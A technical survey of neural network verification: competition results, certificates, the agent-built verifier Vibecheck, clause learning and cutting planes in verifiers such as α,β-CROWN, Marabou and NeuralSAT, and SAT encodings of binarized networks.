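The SAT competition requires a certificate for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers, so the organizers can catch wrong answers caused by solver bugs. The neural network verification competition requires one only for counterexamples, so its organizers cannot check a tool's reasoning when it reports that a property holds.

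SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer states that such answers are not sound. SobolBox still got 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties right, and the competition counts these as verified. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, the same approach led to two penalties.

The VNN-COMP organizers say they eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. They award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing but doesn't rule out wrong answers caused by bugs. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty in 2026, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

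A sound proof can also fail to apply to a network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers treat networks as functions on exact real numbers, while computers round every result. In 2026 the organizers tightened their rules on borderline counterexamples because of such differences. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the code that runs a network. It evaluates eight general software verifiers on 912 test problems written in C, covering networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Hardware teams partly solve a similar problem with equivalence checking.

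### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck came second in 2026, deciding 3,108 instances compared with α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and received no penalties for wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines several published techniques, including α-CROWN's slope optimization, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that the developers call "maybe new".

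Both developers also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that decided 1,378 instances. The comparison is uneven because nnenum runs without a GPU and entered about half as many benchmarks. Still, two people with an agent nearly matched α,β-CROWN, which draws on research papers going back to 2018.

Building a competitive verifier from published methods now takes little effort. SAT solvers have received decades of engineering, which could previously explain the gap between them and network verifiers. If that were the main reason, easier engineering should soon close the gap.

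The scores on image networks give some reason to doubt this. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN proved the same 139 properties. Vibecheck found one more counterexample, and no entrant solved the remaining 22 instances. On CIFAR-100, the two tools' scores differed by two instances. The new implementation reached about the same limit as the old one, which suggests that the method or the time allowed limits the results more than the quality of the code does. But Vibecheck borrowed part of that method, so the two results are not independent. Agents can also search for better bounding methods, and a single two-month project is little evidence of how far such a search could go.

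Coding agents make solvers easier to build, but they do less to make them trustworthy. People may not have read all of an agent's code closely, and a verifier with a subtle error can report false proofs for a long time before anyone finds a counterexample. Checkable certificates would solve this problem whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A better solver also doesn't help anyone decide which property to prove.

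### Attempts on language models

The largest benchmark in the competition, with 1,080 instances, is about language, but verifiers only have to analyse a small classifier, not a language model. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The classifier takes this list as input and recognizes, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning and computed the smallest box that contains all their number lists. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

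The best tools proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. A refutation does not always produce a sentence that fools the classifier, because most points in a box may not match any sentence. A proof covers the variants that the proposers generated, but another paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Some researchers have begun to compute guaranteed bounds inside language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It aims to extend findings about how a model processes one input to a bounded neighbourhood of that input. The experiments bound the attention in the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers for five sample inputs, so the bounds do not cover the text that the model produces.

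In its experiments, CROWN gave better bounds than plain intervals on small models but worse bounds on GPT-2, so results from small networks may not hold for larger ones.

Work at this scale often uses zonotopes, which keep track of how values depend on one another. A zonotope is the set of points

c + e1·g1 + … + ep·gp, with each coefficient e between -1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is a fixed direction. If two neurons depend on the same input, they share a coefficient, and the verifier remembers that they move together. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. At a non-linear step, the verifier substitutes a linear approximation and adds an interval that is guaranteed to contain the error. These errors can build up from layer to layer.

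*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this method to language models with CORA, a verification toolbox that also competed in 2026. According to the paper, verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. NeuralSAT's developers are working on the same problem. Their VNN-COMP 2026 entry cites their paper *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step towards "verifying large GPT models".

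Memory is another obstacle, because a verifier has to store bounds for very many intermediate values. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al.) addresses this by cutting a network into pieces and verifying each piece under an assumption about the values that enter it. If an assumption is too loose for the proof to succeed, the method refines it. On 140 properties of seven networks, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers did on the whole networks. The assumptions play a similar role to the interpolants in a proofdoor, since each has to summarize one part of the problem precisely enough for the next.

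## Clause learning inside neural network verifiers

Clause learning is the most direct test of whether SAT methods transfer, because network verifiers also search a tree of yes-or-no choices. NeuralSAT has used it from the start, and α,β-CROWN later gained a version. Several published experiments measure how much learned clauses help a verifier.

### From a refuted case to a clause

In a network verifier, a literal gives the phase of one neuron, such as "neuron 7 is active". Each branch in branch and bound is a list of such phases. The verifier reaches a conflict when its bounds prove that no input with those phases violates the property. It can then learn the clause that at least one of those phases must be different. The clause holds for the whole problem, so the verifier can use it in every other branch.

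Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn such clauses into inequalities. Their method is called BICCOS and is now part of α,β-CROWN. Let p_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the verifier has refuted the case in which the neurons in a set A are active and those in a set I are inactive. For any input, the number of these neurons whose phase matches the refuted case is

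sum over A of p_i + sum over I of (1 - p_i).

A counterexample must differ from the refuted case in at least one neuron, so for a counterexample this number is at most |A| + |I| - 1. Subtracting |I| from both sides gives the cut

sum over A of p_i - sum over I of p_i ≤ |A| - 1.

If the refuted case makes neurons 1 and 2 active, the cut is p1 + p2 ≤ 1. When p1 and p2 can only be 0 or 1, this is the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive". But the verifier computes its bounds on a relaxed problem in which each p can be any fraction from 0 to 1. The cut also excludes fractional combinations such as p1 = p2 = 0.7, so, unlike a clause in a SAT solver, it can tighten a bound before the verifier has split either neuron.

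### An example with three neurons

Adding a third input and a third neuron to the earlier two-neuron network shows what a learned clause can save. The inputs x1, x2 and x3 lie between -1 and 1, and the network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), h3 = ReLU(x3/2), y = h1 + h2 + h3.

The property is y ≤ 2.8. It holds because h1 + h2 is at most 2 and h3 is at most 1/2, but the straight-line bounds prove only y ≤ 3.5.

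Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 3, then neuron 1, then neuron 2, and starts with the case in which all three are active. There y = 2·x1 + h3 ≤ 2.5, so the case contains no counterexample. The obvious clause to learn, "neuron 1, 2 or 3 is inactive", doesn't help with the rest of the search, because every remaining case already has at least one of the three neurons inactive. Zhou and colleagues point out that in any search tree, a clause that lists all the decisions leading to a refuted case excludes only that case.

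The clause becomes useful once the verifier removes the phases that the refutation did not need. A counterexample in this case would have to satisfy

- y > 2.8
- y = h1 + h2 + h3
- h1 = x1 + x2, because neuron 1 is active
- h2 = x1 - x2, because neuron 2 is active
- x1 ≤ 1
- h3 ≤ 1/2, which holds in either phase of neuron 3.

Combining these lines gives 2.8 < y = 2·x1 + h3 ≤ 2.5, which is impossible. The derivation does not use the phase of neuron 3, so the verifier can learn the shorter clause "neuron 1 or neuron 2 is inactive".

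This clause saves work in the branch where neuron 3 is inactive. Without it, the verifier must bound three cases there: neuron 1 inactive, neuron 1 active with neuron 2 inactive, and both active. The clause removes the last case. The cut p1 + p2 ≤ 1 removes the need to split this branch further. In the relaxed problem, a neuron's output is at most its largest possible input times p, so h1 ≤ 2·p1 and h2 ≤ 2·p2. With h3 = 0, this gives y ≤ 2·(p1 + p2) ≤ 2. The whole search takes six cases without learning, five with the clause and four with the cut.

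### Two ways to shorten a clause

PICID, the verifier that Isac and colleagues built on Marabou, finds the necessary phases as in the example. It relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. If such a system has no solution, one can multiply its inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ -1. Inequalities with a multiplier of zero are not needed for the contradiction. Linear programming produces the multipliers as a by-product when it finds a case infeasible.

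PICID then traces each bound in the contradiction to its origin. A bound that holds for the original problem adds nothing to the clause. If a bound came from a decision about a neuron's phase, that phase goes into the clause. If it came from an earlier deduction in the search, PICID repeats the analysis on that deduction's proof. PICID also discards deductions that are not needed to derive the contradiction. A CDCL solver traces a conflict through the clauses that caused it in a similar way, but it uses resolution steps where PICID uses sums of inequalities.

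To shorten a clause, BICCOS scores each phase in a refuted case by how much the bound improved when the verifier fixed that phase. It then drops some of the phases that contributed least and recomputes the bound. If the bound still refutes the case, the shorter combination becomes a cut. Zhou and colleagues used one round of this in their experiments and dropped at most half of the phases, so a cut from a case with twenty decisions keeps at least about ten phases.

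BICCOS explores cases near the top of the tree before deeper ones so that it starts with shorter combinations. It can also grow several shallow trees first, each with a different order of splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others, and even an unshortened cut can help there because the other trees split differently.

### How much learned clauses help

The BICCOS experiments come close to a direct test, because Zhou and colleagues ran the same verifier with and without the learned cuts, using the same branching rule. The table shows the percentage of images each version proved robust. The upper limit is the percentage of images for which an attack found no counterexample. The last two columns give the average number of cases visited on the harder images that each version proved robust.

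| Networks | Proved without cuts | Proved with cuts | Upper limit | Cases without cuts | Cases with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 3,145 | 3,331 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 63,810 | 18,614 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 24,966 | 11,832 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 18,106 | 9,804 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 1,886 | 1,465 |
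| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 907 | 903 |

The cuts led to more proofs on every network in the table, so facts learned in one part of the search do help elsewhere. But the gains are only 2 to 5.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which had the most room for improvement, the cuts closed 3 of the 24.5 points between the baseline and the upper limit. They also reduced the number of cases by about half or more on three of the CIFAR networks, though the counts for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet fell much less than those for the smaller CIFAR networks. These counts are only a rough guide, because each version's average covers only the images that version proved.

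Clause learning probably helps less in neural network verifiers than in SAT solvers, partly because the verifiers prune better without it. A plain backtracking SAT solver has little besides unit propagation to prune its search tree, while a network verifier can use bounds that took years to develop.

The corresponding experiment on NeuralSAT tests clause learning less directly, because both versions of the verifier learned clauses. Duong and colleagues compared the full verifier with a version that never restarts. They generated 60 hard robustness problems on CIFAR networks, leaving out any that two rival verifiers could solve within 20 seconds, and allowed 1,800 seconds for each. Restarts raised the number of proofs from 38 to 58. NeuralSAT keeps its learned clauses when it restarts, so Duong and colleagues credit the improvement to the combination of restarts and clause learning. They add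 that restarting without learned clauses would amount to rerunning the verifier with a different random seed.

However, a different seed can help on its own when the first splits were poor choices. A version that restarts but discards its clauses would show how much of the gain comes from the clauses. The median number of decisions fell by only 9 per cent with restarts, which suggests that the clauses didn't greatly shrink the typical search. α,β-CROWN, which had no learned cuts at the time, proved all 60.

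Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. PICID raised the number of proofs from 82 to 95 on ACAS Xu, from 202 to 246 on the sentence classifiers of the SafeNLP benchmark, and from 165 to 209 on MNIST. On true properties that every tested configuration could prove, it was 2.3 to 5 times faster. But PICID also uses a modern SAT solver and a different branching rule, so some of the improvement may not come from learned clauses. NeuralSAT, which computes stronger bounds, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu properties in the same study and took 76 seconds on average, compared with 631 for PICID.

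PICID is somewhat slower because it produces certificates, which the verification competition does not yet require. It records each learned clause together with its proof, and an independent program can check the result. Over 99 per cent of its proofs passed the check. On one problem PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, and gaps in the proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

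### Carrying conflicts over to the next query

Engineers often run a verifier on a series of related queries about the same network. For example, they may try a radius of 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075 to find the largest region around an image in which the classification does not change. Most verifiers start each search from scratch.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* shows when a verifier can reuse learned clauses. Suppose a new query allows no inputs that the old query excluded and counts no additional outputs as violations. Any counterexample to the new query would then also be a counterexample to the old one, so a combination of phases that contained none for the old query contains none for the new one. A clause learned at radius 0.1 therefore holds at 0.05 and 0.075, but a clause learned at 0.05 might fail at 0.075. Because the search for the radius moves up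 and down, the verifier has to select clauses learned at radii larger than the current one.

The researchers added this to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

- Stability radius. For 1,000 MNIST images, average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of radii found within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- Splitting the input region. They took 491 queries from the training of a safety certificate for spacecraft docking. When a query timed out, the verifier cut its input region in half and passed the clauses on to both halves. Average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
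- Explaining a classification. The verifier looked for a small set of pixels that fixes a network's answer on a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced clauses that it could reuse, and on those the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

Clause learning suits reuse across queries because each new query has its own search tree, where even an unshortened clause can apply. Still, the verifier rarely used its inherited clauses. In the radius task, it recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, and inherited clauses pruned a case or forced a phase only 8 times. In the docking task, there were 8 conflicts and fewer than 2 such uses. A single use near the top of the tree can save a large part of the search, which may explain how so few uses nearly halved the time.

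### Lookahead lemmas

The methods described so far learn clauses only after a case has failed. Davis and Wu have the verifier look for clauses before the search begins. It fixes one unstable neuron to active, computes quick bounds, and then does the same with the neuron inactive. If the bounds rule out every counterexample in one phase, any counterexample must have the neuron in the other phase. If fixing neuron 1 to active forces neuron 5 to be inactive, the verifier learns the two-literal clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is inactive".

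On the three-neuron network, these probes are enough to prove y ≤ 2.8 without any search. If neuron 1 is inactive, then y = h2 + h3 ≤ 2.5, so a counterexample would need neuron 1 active, and by the same reasoning neuron 2 as well. But y is also at most 2.5 when both are active, so there is no counterexample.

A SAT solver holds all the clauses and checks each new case against them. The verifier also uses the clauses from the probes to shorten those that PICID or BICCOS learns later. If "neuron 1 active" implies "neuron 5 inactive", a clause that forbids a combination containing both phases can drop the second. When the search establishes new phases for the whole problem, the verifier can repeat the probes and may learn more from them.

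The probes also tighten the numerical bounds. Suppose neuron 9's input lies between -1 and 2 when neuron 1 is active, and between -2 and 1 when it is inactive. Neuron 1 must be in one of these phases, so neuron 9's input lies between -2 and 2. If the verifier's original range was -3 to 4, the probe has tightened it without settling any neuron's phase.

Davis and Wu added the method to two verifiers that already learned clauses, Marabou with PICID and α,β-CROWN with BICCOS.

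| Verifier | Problems | Proofs before | Proofs after | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou | SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 9 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 18 | 16 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 35 | 33 |
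| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

The method found more proofs on every set, but it found 21 fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP. Davis and Wu attribute this to a change in the order in which Marabou explored its cases.

Marabou gained far more proofs from the lemmas than α,β-CROWN did, partly because it started with far more unsolved problems. Without the lemmas, Marabou timed out on 400 problems and α,β-CROWN on 88. The lemmas removed 16 per cent of Marabou's timeouts and 10 per cent of α,β-CROWN's, a much smaller difference than in the raw counts. Some of the remaining properties may be false, in which case no method can prove them.

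Marabou's weaker bounds probably explain much of the rest. Marabou's best result was on ACAS Xu, where the lemmas removed 25 of 40 timeouts. It had 20 minutes per problem, while the leading tools in the 2026 competition decided every ACAS Xu query within 116 seconds. The lemmas therefore helped most on problems that other verifiers already solve by other methods.

The MNIST results also suggest that much of the gain came from tighter bounds. Marabou's proofs on MNIST averaged only 16 cases without the lemmas and 13 with them, which left little opportunity to reuse a clause. But the probes tightened an average of about 1,000 neuron bounds per problem. On all three Marabou sets, checking cases against the clauses pruned only about 1 per cent of those checked. On α,β-CROWN it pruned between 2 and 7 per cent.

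The lemmas improve α,β-CROWN so little that the choice of baseline matters. Zhou and colleagues reported results for BICCOS on what appear to be the same four sets of 200 images, since both teams report the same number of images without a known counterexample in each set. Their basic version proved 95, 94, 104 and 140 of them. Davis and Wu's baseline proved 91, 88, 95 and 131, or 92, 90, 97 and 135 with the lemmas. The two teams used different hardware and possibly different settings, but the difference between their baselines is larger than the effect of the lemmas. The lemmas may still help a better-tuned version, but these numbers are not evidence that they would.

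### What a deduction costs

When a SAT solver sets a variable, it checks a few clauses that contain the variable and can often make millions of deductions per second. A network verifier that fixes a neuron's phase has to compute new bounds for the neurons in all later layers, even if only one of those neurons changes phase as a result.

Davis and Wu's measurements give a rough estimate of how long probing takes. On MNIST, Marabou probed both phases of about 350 neurons per problem in an average of 135 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds per phase. On the CNN-B-Adv network, α,β-CROWN probed both phases of about 2,300 neurons per problem in 4 seconds, or just under a millisecond per phase. α,β-CROWN is faster because it can process many probes at once on a GPU and uses a single quick round of bounds for each.

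One pass through the network produces bounds for every neuron, so the verifier can make many deductions at once. In NeuralSAT, checking all the neurons for newly settled phases added only about 4 per cent to the running time on average. Using a learned clause also takes almost no time, since a SAT solver does the checking. Computing the bounds that lead to a clause, and then shortening the clause, takes much longer. In BICCOS, shortening added between 3 and 20 seconds on hard problems, which had time limits of a few minutes.

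Each case takes a neural network verifier a lot of computation, so a few good clauses can save more computation than it takes to learn them. But for the same reason, the verifier visits far fewer cases than a SAT solver does and has fewer conflicts to learn from. Using only its learned cuts, BICCOS produced an average of between about 90 and 170 cuts per hard problem. SAT solvers can learn that many clauses in a fraction of a second, and they rely on large numbers of clauses that each help only a little.

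### Do the clauses stay short?

Longer learned clauses are much less useful, and neural networks are likely to produce long ones. A gate in a circuit usually has two or three inputs, and a conflict often involves only a small part of the circuit. By contrast, a neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron in the previous layer. If a refutation adds up small contributions from fifty fixed neurons, the learned clause may have to include all fifty, which would make it almost useless.

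There are few published measurements of clause length. Duong and colleagues report that NeuralSAT's learned clauses averaged 16 phases on their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons. They calculate that such a clause blocks 2^62,448 assignments and conclude that clause learning becomes more powerful as networks grow.

The number of assignments a clause blocks overstates how much the clause saves. A 16-phase clause excludes only one in 65,536 of the 2^62,464 possible assignments, so the verifier would have to learn at least 65,536 clauses of that length to cover the whole space. Most of the 62,464 neurons may also be stable, in which case most of the blocked assignments could never occur. Still, the average of 16 is encouraging because it shows that clauses in a large network don't have to mention thousands of neurons. Judging whether they are short enough would also require knowing the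 number of decisions behind each conflict. A 16-phase clause learned from a case with 16 decisions excludes only that case, while one learned from a case with 60 decisions applies to a large part of the tree.

Davis and Wu provide indirect evidence. On Marabou, their procedure shortened between 93 and 96 per cent of the clauses it tried, so PICID's clauses usually contained phases that the refutation did not need. On α,β-CROWN, it shortened between 16 and 47 per cent of the cuts. The lower rate could mean that BICCOS had already removed most of the unnecessary phases, or that refutations in these larger networks depend on many neurons at once.

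The two-literal clauses from lookahead avoid the problem, since each excludes a quarter of all phase combinations. The verifier can find them only where one neuron's phase determines another's without further decisions. Lookahead misses relations that involve many neurons together, which dense layers could easily produce. Training the same architecture at several widths and recording clause length alongside search depth would show whether clauses get longer as layers get wider.

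### Random formulas written as networks

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition lets researchers compare verifiers with SAT solvers on the same problems. It consists of random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as neural networks. A modern SAT solver usually solves formulas of this size in a small fraction of a second, although random formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs as they grow.

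The encoding from the hardness proof, with one neuron per clause and a penalty for fractional inputs, shows why the same formula is harder for a verifier than for a SAT solver. Random formulas are hardest at 4.25 clauses per variable, which is 425 clauses for 100 variables. The network for such a formula has about 525 ReLUs, not many more than the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. To prove the formula unsatisfiable, the verifier must show that the output y is at least 1/2 everywhere.

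Straight-line bounds do not help at the start. The penalty for a variable x is x - ReLU(2x - 1), where 2x - 1 lies between -1 and 1. The upper line for this ReLU is x, so in the relaxed problem the penalty can be 0 for every x. With all inputs at 1/2, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause neuron outputs 0. The bound is therefore y ≥ 0, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

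Splitting on a variable's penalty neuron amounts to setting the variable to true or false. The bound stays at 0 as long as every clause without a true literal has at least two undecided literals, because setting those literals to 1/2 satisfies the relaxed clause. The verifier's arithmetic therefore starts to help only when a clause has no true literal and one undecided literal left, which is also when a SAT solver's unit propagation starts. On these networks, the verifier's bounds take much more computation than a Boolean check and prune no earlier.

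A clause-learning verifier such as NeuralSAT is also at a disadvantage because it has to rediscover the 425 clauses that the SAT solver receives with the formula. It learns them from conflicts, each of which requires computing bounds.

A verifier that times out on such a network has failed on a problem that is easy in its original form. This failure shows a limit of verifiers on discrete problems. It does not imply that they will struggle on trained networks of the same size, where bounds often fix the states of most neurons before the search begins. The failure also means that translating a Boolean problem into real-valued arithmetic can hide the structure that a SAT solver needs. When a network's own weights and activations take only two values, researchers can avoid that translation and give the solver an exact formula.

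## Networks made of Boolean parts, given directly to SAT solvers

In a binarized network, every weight and activation is usually either -1 or +1. Engineers developed such networks for phones and embedded devices because they need little memory and power. The training program stores a real number for each weight, uses only its sign to compute the network's output, and adjusts the number in small steps by gradient descent, as in ordinary training. Trained networks might be hard to verify because they use continuous arithmetic, or because gradient descent produces nothing a solver can exploit. Binarized networks are also trained by gradient descent but don't use continuous arithmetic, so verifying them helps show which explanation is right.

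### One neuron as a counting constraint

Take a neuron with inputs a, b and c, each -1 or +1, and weights 1, -1 and 1. It outputs +1 if a - b + c ≥ 0, and -1 otherwise. Each of the three terms is -1 or +1, so the sum reaches 0 exactly when at least two of them are +1. With true for +1 and false for -1, the neuron is

y is true if and only if at least 2 of {a, not b, c} are true.

Every neuron in a binarized network has this form. Most also scale and shift their sums by real numbers, but that only moves the threshold. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and outputs +1 when its sum is at least 7.3. If t of the terms are +1 and the rest are -1, the sum is t - (100 - t) = 2t - 100, so the condition is t ≥ 53.65. Since t is a whole number, this is the same as t ≥ 54, so the formula describes the network exactly.

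The three-input neuron takes six clauses, such as "not y or a or not b". Listing clauses in the same way for the 100-input neuron would take more than 10^28 of them, so encoders add a counter. They introduce a variable r(i, j) that means "at least j of the first i literals are true" and link these variables by the rule

r(i, j) if and only if r(i-1, j) or (literal i and r(i-1, j-1)).

The last variable, r(100, 54), equals the neuron's output. This counter needs about 100 × 54 = 5,400 variables for one neuron.

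Besides the problem of size, unit propagation deduces less from each decision in these networks than in ordinary circuits. A single false input settles the output of an "and" gate, so unit propagation can carry a decision a long way through a circuit. The 100-input neuron's output is settled only when 54 of its literals are true or 47 are false. If the literals come out true or false at random, the solver has to fix about 90 of them before it can deduce the output.

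Propagation from the output back to the inputs is weak too. In the small neuron, if y is true and a is false, b must be false and c must be true. But if y has no value yet, the solver can deduce nothing from setting a to false, because any values of b and c are consistent with one of the two outputs. Usually y has no value, because it is an input to the next layer, where the neurons have the same problem. The solver therefore makes many decisions before it reaches a conflict.

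Propagation through a counter effectively tracks the smallest and largest count still possible. These are the plain interval bounds that were too weak in the two-neuron example. A SAT solver on a binarized network must compensate for weak bounds by learning clauses, which can be long. Explaining why the 100-input neuron is false may take 47 literals. Counter variables can shorten such a clause, since one of them can stand for "at least 20 of the first 40". However, they only cover partial counts that follow the encoder's ordering of the inputs.

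### The first exact encodings

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, represented the network as a hardware circuit. Their program turned each neuron into a module that counts matches between inputs and weights, then wired the modules together. It added a module for the property to form a miter, which in this case outputs 1 if the network violates the property. The hardware design tools Yosys and ABC converted the miter to clauses for the solver CryptoMiniSat.

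Each query required the solver to determine whether any image in the whole input space could give two classes, such as "stop" and "priority road", a high score at once. On a digit classifier with 300 hidden neurons, the solver answered three of four queries in a little over two minutes each and did not answer the fourth within 90 minutes. On a traffic-sign network with 3,000 hidden neurons, it ran out of memory every time.

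Cheng and colleagues then shared counters between neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on inputs 1, 3 and 4, one counter for those inputs can serve both. Finding the best way to share counters is NP-hard, so they used a greedy method. Sharing at least halved the solving time on most queries, and the solver now answered every query on the largest network in under ten minutes.

Only two of the 13 queries ended in a proof, while ten ended in an example of the forbidden behaviour and one remained undecided. Both proofs were for scores of at least 90 per cent of the maximum, and sharing slowed one of them from 31 minutes to 41. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the undecided query is close to the score at which the answer changes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Random formulas are also hardest near such a point.

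They also proved that verifying binarized networks is NP-complete. An ordinary clause is a counting constraint with threshold 1, so a layer with one neuron per clause can encode any formula. Verification therefore remains hard in the worst case even when the arithmetic is discrete.

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues wrote the clauses directly, using counters like the one above. Their networks had 500 hidden neurons, and the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. They tested local robustness on 200 images from each of three sets of handwritten digits, allowing 300 seconds per image.

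On ordinary digits, the solver Glucose settled between 180 and 191 of the 200 queries, depending on how much each pixel could change. On digits with photographs in the background, it settled 191 when each pixel could change by one brightness level, but only 104 when the limit was five levels. The number of images it proved robust fell from 138 to 3. Part of that drop occurred because larger changes fool the network more often, but the solver also left 96 queries unanswered at five levels. Formula size alone does not explain the timeouts, because solvers can easily handle some chip formulas with millions of variables.

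The same study also tested a method that uses the network's division into layers. One solver looked for first-layer outputs that some allowed image could produce, and a second checked whether the remaining layers could turn them into a wrong answer. If they could not, the second solver identified which of those outputs were enough to prevent a wrong answer, and the procedure excluded every case that shared them. These exclusions are interpolants, like the summaries in a proofdoor. The procedure settled 12 more queries than plain SAT solving on the harder digits at the two larger perturbations, but 3 to 9 fewer on the ordinary digits. The boundary between layers was a natural place to cut the formula, but either short summaries did not reliably exist there or the procedure did not find them.

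### Allowing weights to be zero

Two years later, some of the same researchers changed the networks instead of the solver. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) first identifies what makes binarized networks hard for SAT solvers. Every weight is -1 or +1, so no input drops out of a neuron's count, and the formula is as dense as it can be. The "if and only if" in each constraint weakens propagation. Neurons in the same layer count over the same inputs, but training does not arrange their weights in patterns that would let them share much of the counting. The paper also notes that conflicts come mainly from the constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, so a solver should work from one end of the network towards the other, which no solver at the time did.

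Their main remedy was to allow a third weight value, zero. During training, any weight whose underlying real number is close to zero becomes exactly zero, so that input no longer affects the neuron. If the weights 1, -1 and 1 become 1, 0 and 0, a count over three literals can simplify to "y if and only if a".

The tests used networks with 1,100 hidden neurons and 623,000 weights, three to ten times as many as in earlier work. The tasks used ordinary digits, pictures of clothing, and digits with a background. Training for some networks also rewarded stable neurons, meaning neurons whose sign cannot change over the allowed inputs.

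| Training | Digits | Clothing | Digits with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binarized: accuracy | 96.5% | 82.1% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary binarized: weights | 623,000 | 623,000 | 623,000 |
| Zeros allowed: accuracy | 96.4% | 84.1% | 78.2% |
| Zeros allowed: non-zero weights | 32,000 | 37,000 | 41,000 |
| Zeros allowed, stable neurons rewarded: accuracy | 95.9% | 83.2% | 78.3% |

The solver settled no robustness queries on the ordinary networks. On the networks with many weights set to zero, it settled at least 95 per cent of queries within 100 seconds in all but one of the settings tested. Setting these weights to zero lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on ordinary digits and raised it on the other two tasks, which suggests that most of the original weights were not needed. On the digit network, the average number of inputs per neuron fell from about 560 to about 30, which is still far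 more than a logic gate has but few enough for propagation to start working.

Most of the failures on ordinary networks came from running out of memory, and the researchers stopped the encoding program if it needed more than 10 gigabytes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how hard the search itself would have been. The queries were also easier than the number of pixels suggests, because the first layer rounds each pixel to black or white. A small change in brightness can flip only the pixels near the cut-off, and the rest are constants in the formula.

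Rewarding stability fixed about 40 per cent of the neurons on average and made the solver three to six times faster, but it did not make the networks safer. A network can be easy to verify because its faults are easy to find. In one comparison on ordinary digits, attacks succeeded on 13 of 100 images without the reward and on 43 with it.

The smaller formulas also made it possible to estimate what share of the allowed changes fools the network, which most network verifiers do not do. A program that estimates the number of satisfying assignments did this within ten minutes for about 80 per cent of the images that had any counterexample. The average share ranged from 4 to 17 per cent. Earlier researchers had needed up to 24 hours per query on a network with about 50,000 parameters, and had left many queries unanswered.

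### Where the zeros fall, and how high the thresholds are

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the solver and the training. They extended MiniSat to store each neuron as a single counting constraint, with running totals of its true and false literals, so the solver no longer needs thousands of counter variables per neuron. The modified solver can't learn clauses about partial counts, but it was still more than a hundred times faster than unmodified MiniSat on a digit-recognition network. In comparisons covering more networks and solvers, the speed-up in average solving time ranged from 1.35 to about 5,100 times.

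One of the rival solvers, RoundingSat, can derive new linear inequalities, which lets it use a stronger kind of proof than resolution. It usually beat MiniSat but never the modified version, so fast counting helped more on these problems than stronger proofs did.

Once memory was no longer the limit, Jia and Rinard could see which networks were hard to search. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Setting small weights to zero in one digit-recognition network made 81 per cent of its weights zero, but most of these were in a single large layer. Only 16 per cent of the first layer's weights were zero, and each weight in that layer appears in the constraints for many image positions. They therefore gave every weight a separate trainable switch that controls whether the weight is kept, independently of its sign. In the new network,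 84 per cent of the weights were zero overall, and at least 83 per cent in every layer. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 97.4 per cent, and the average solving time on 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

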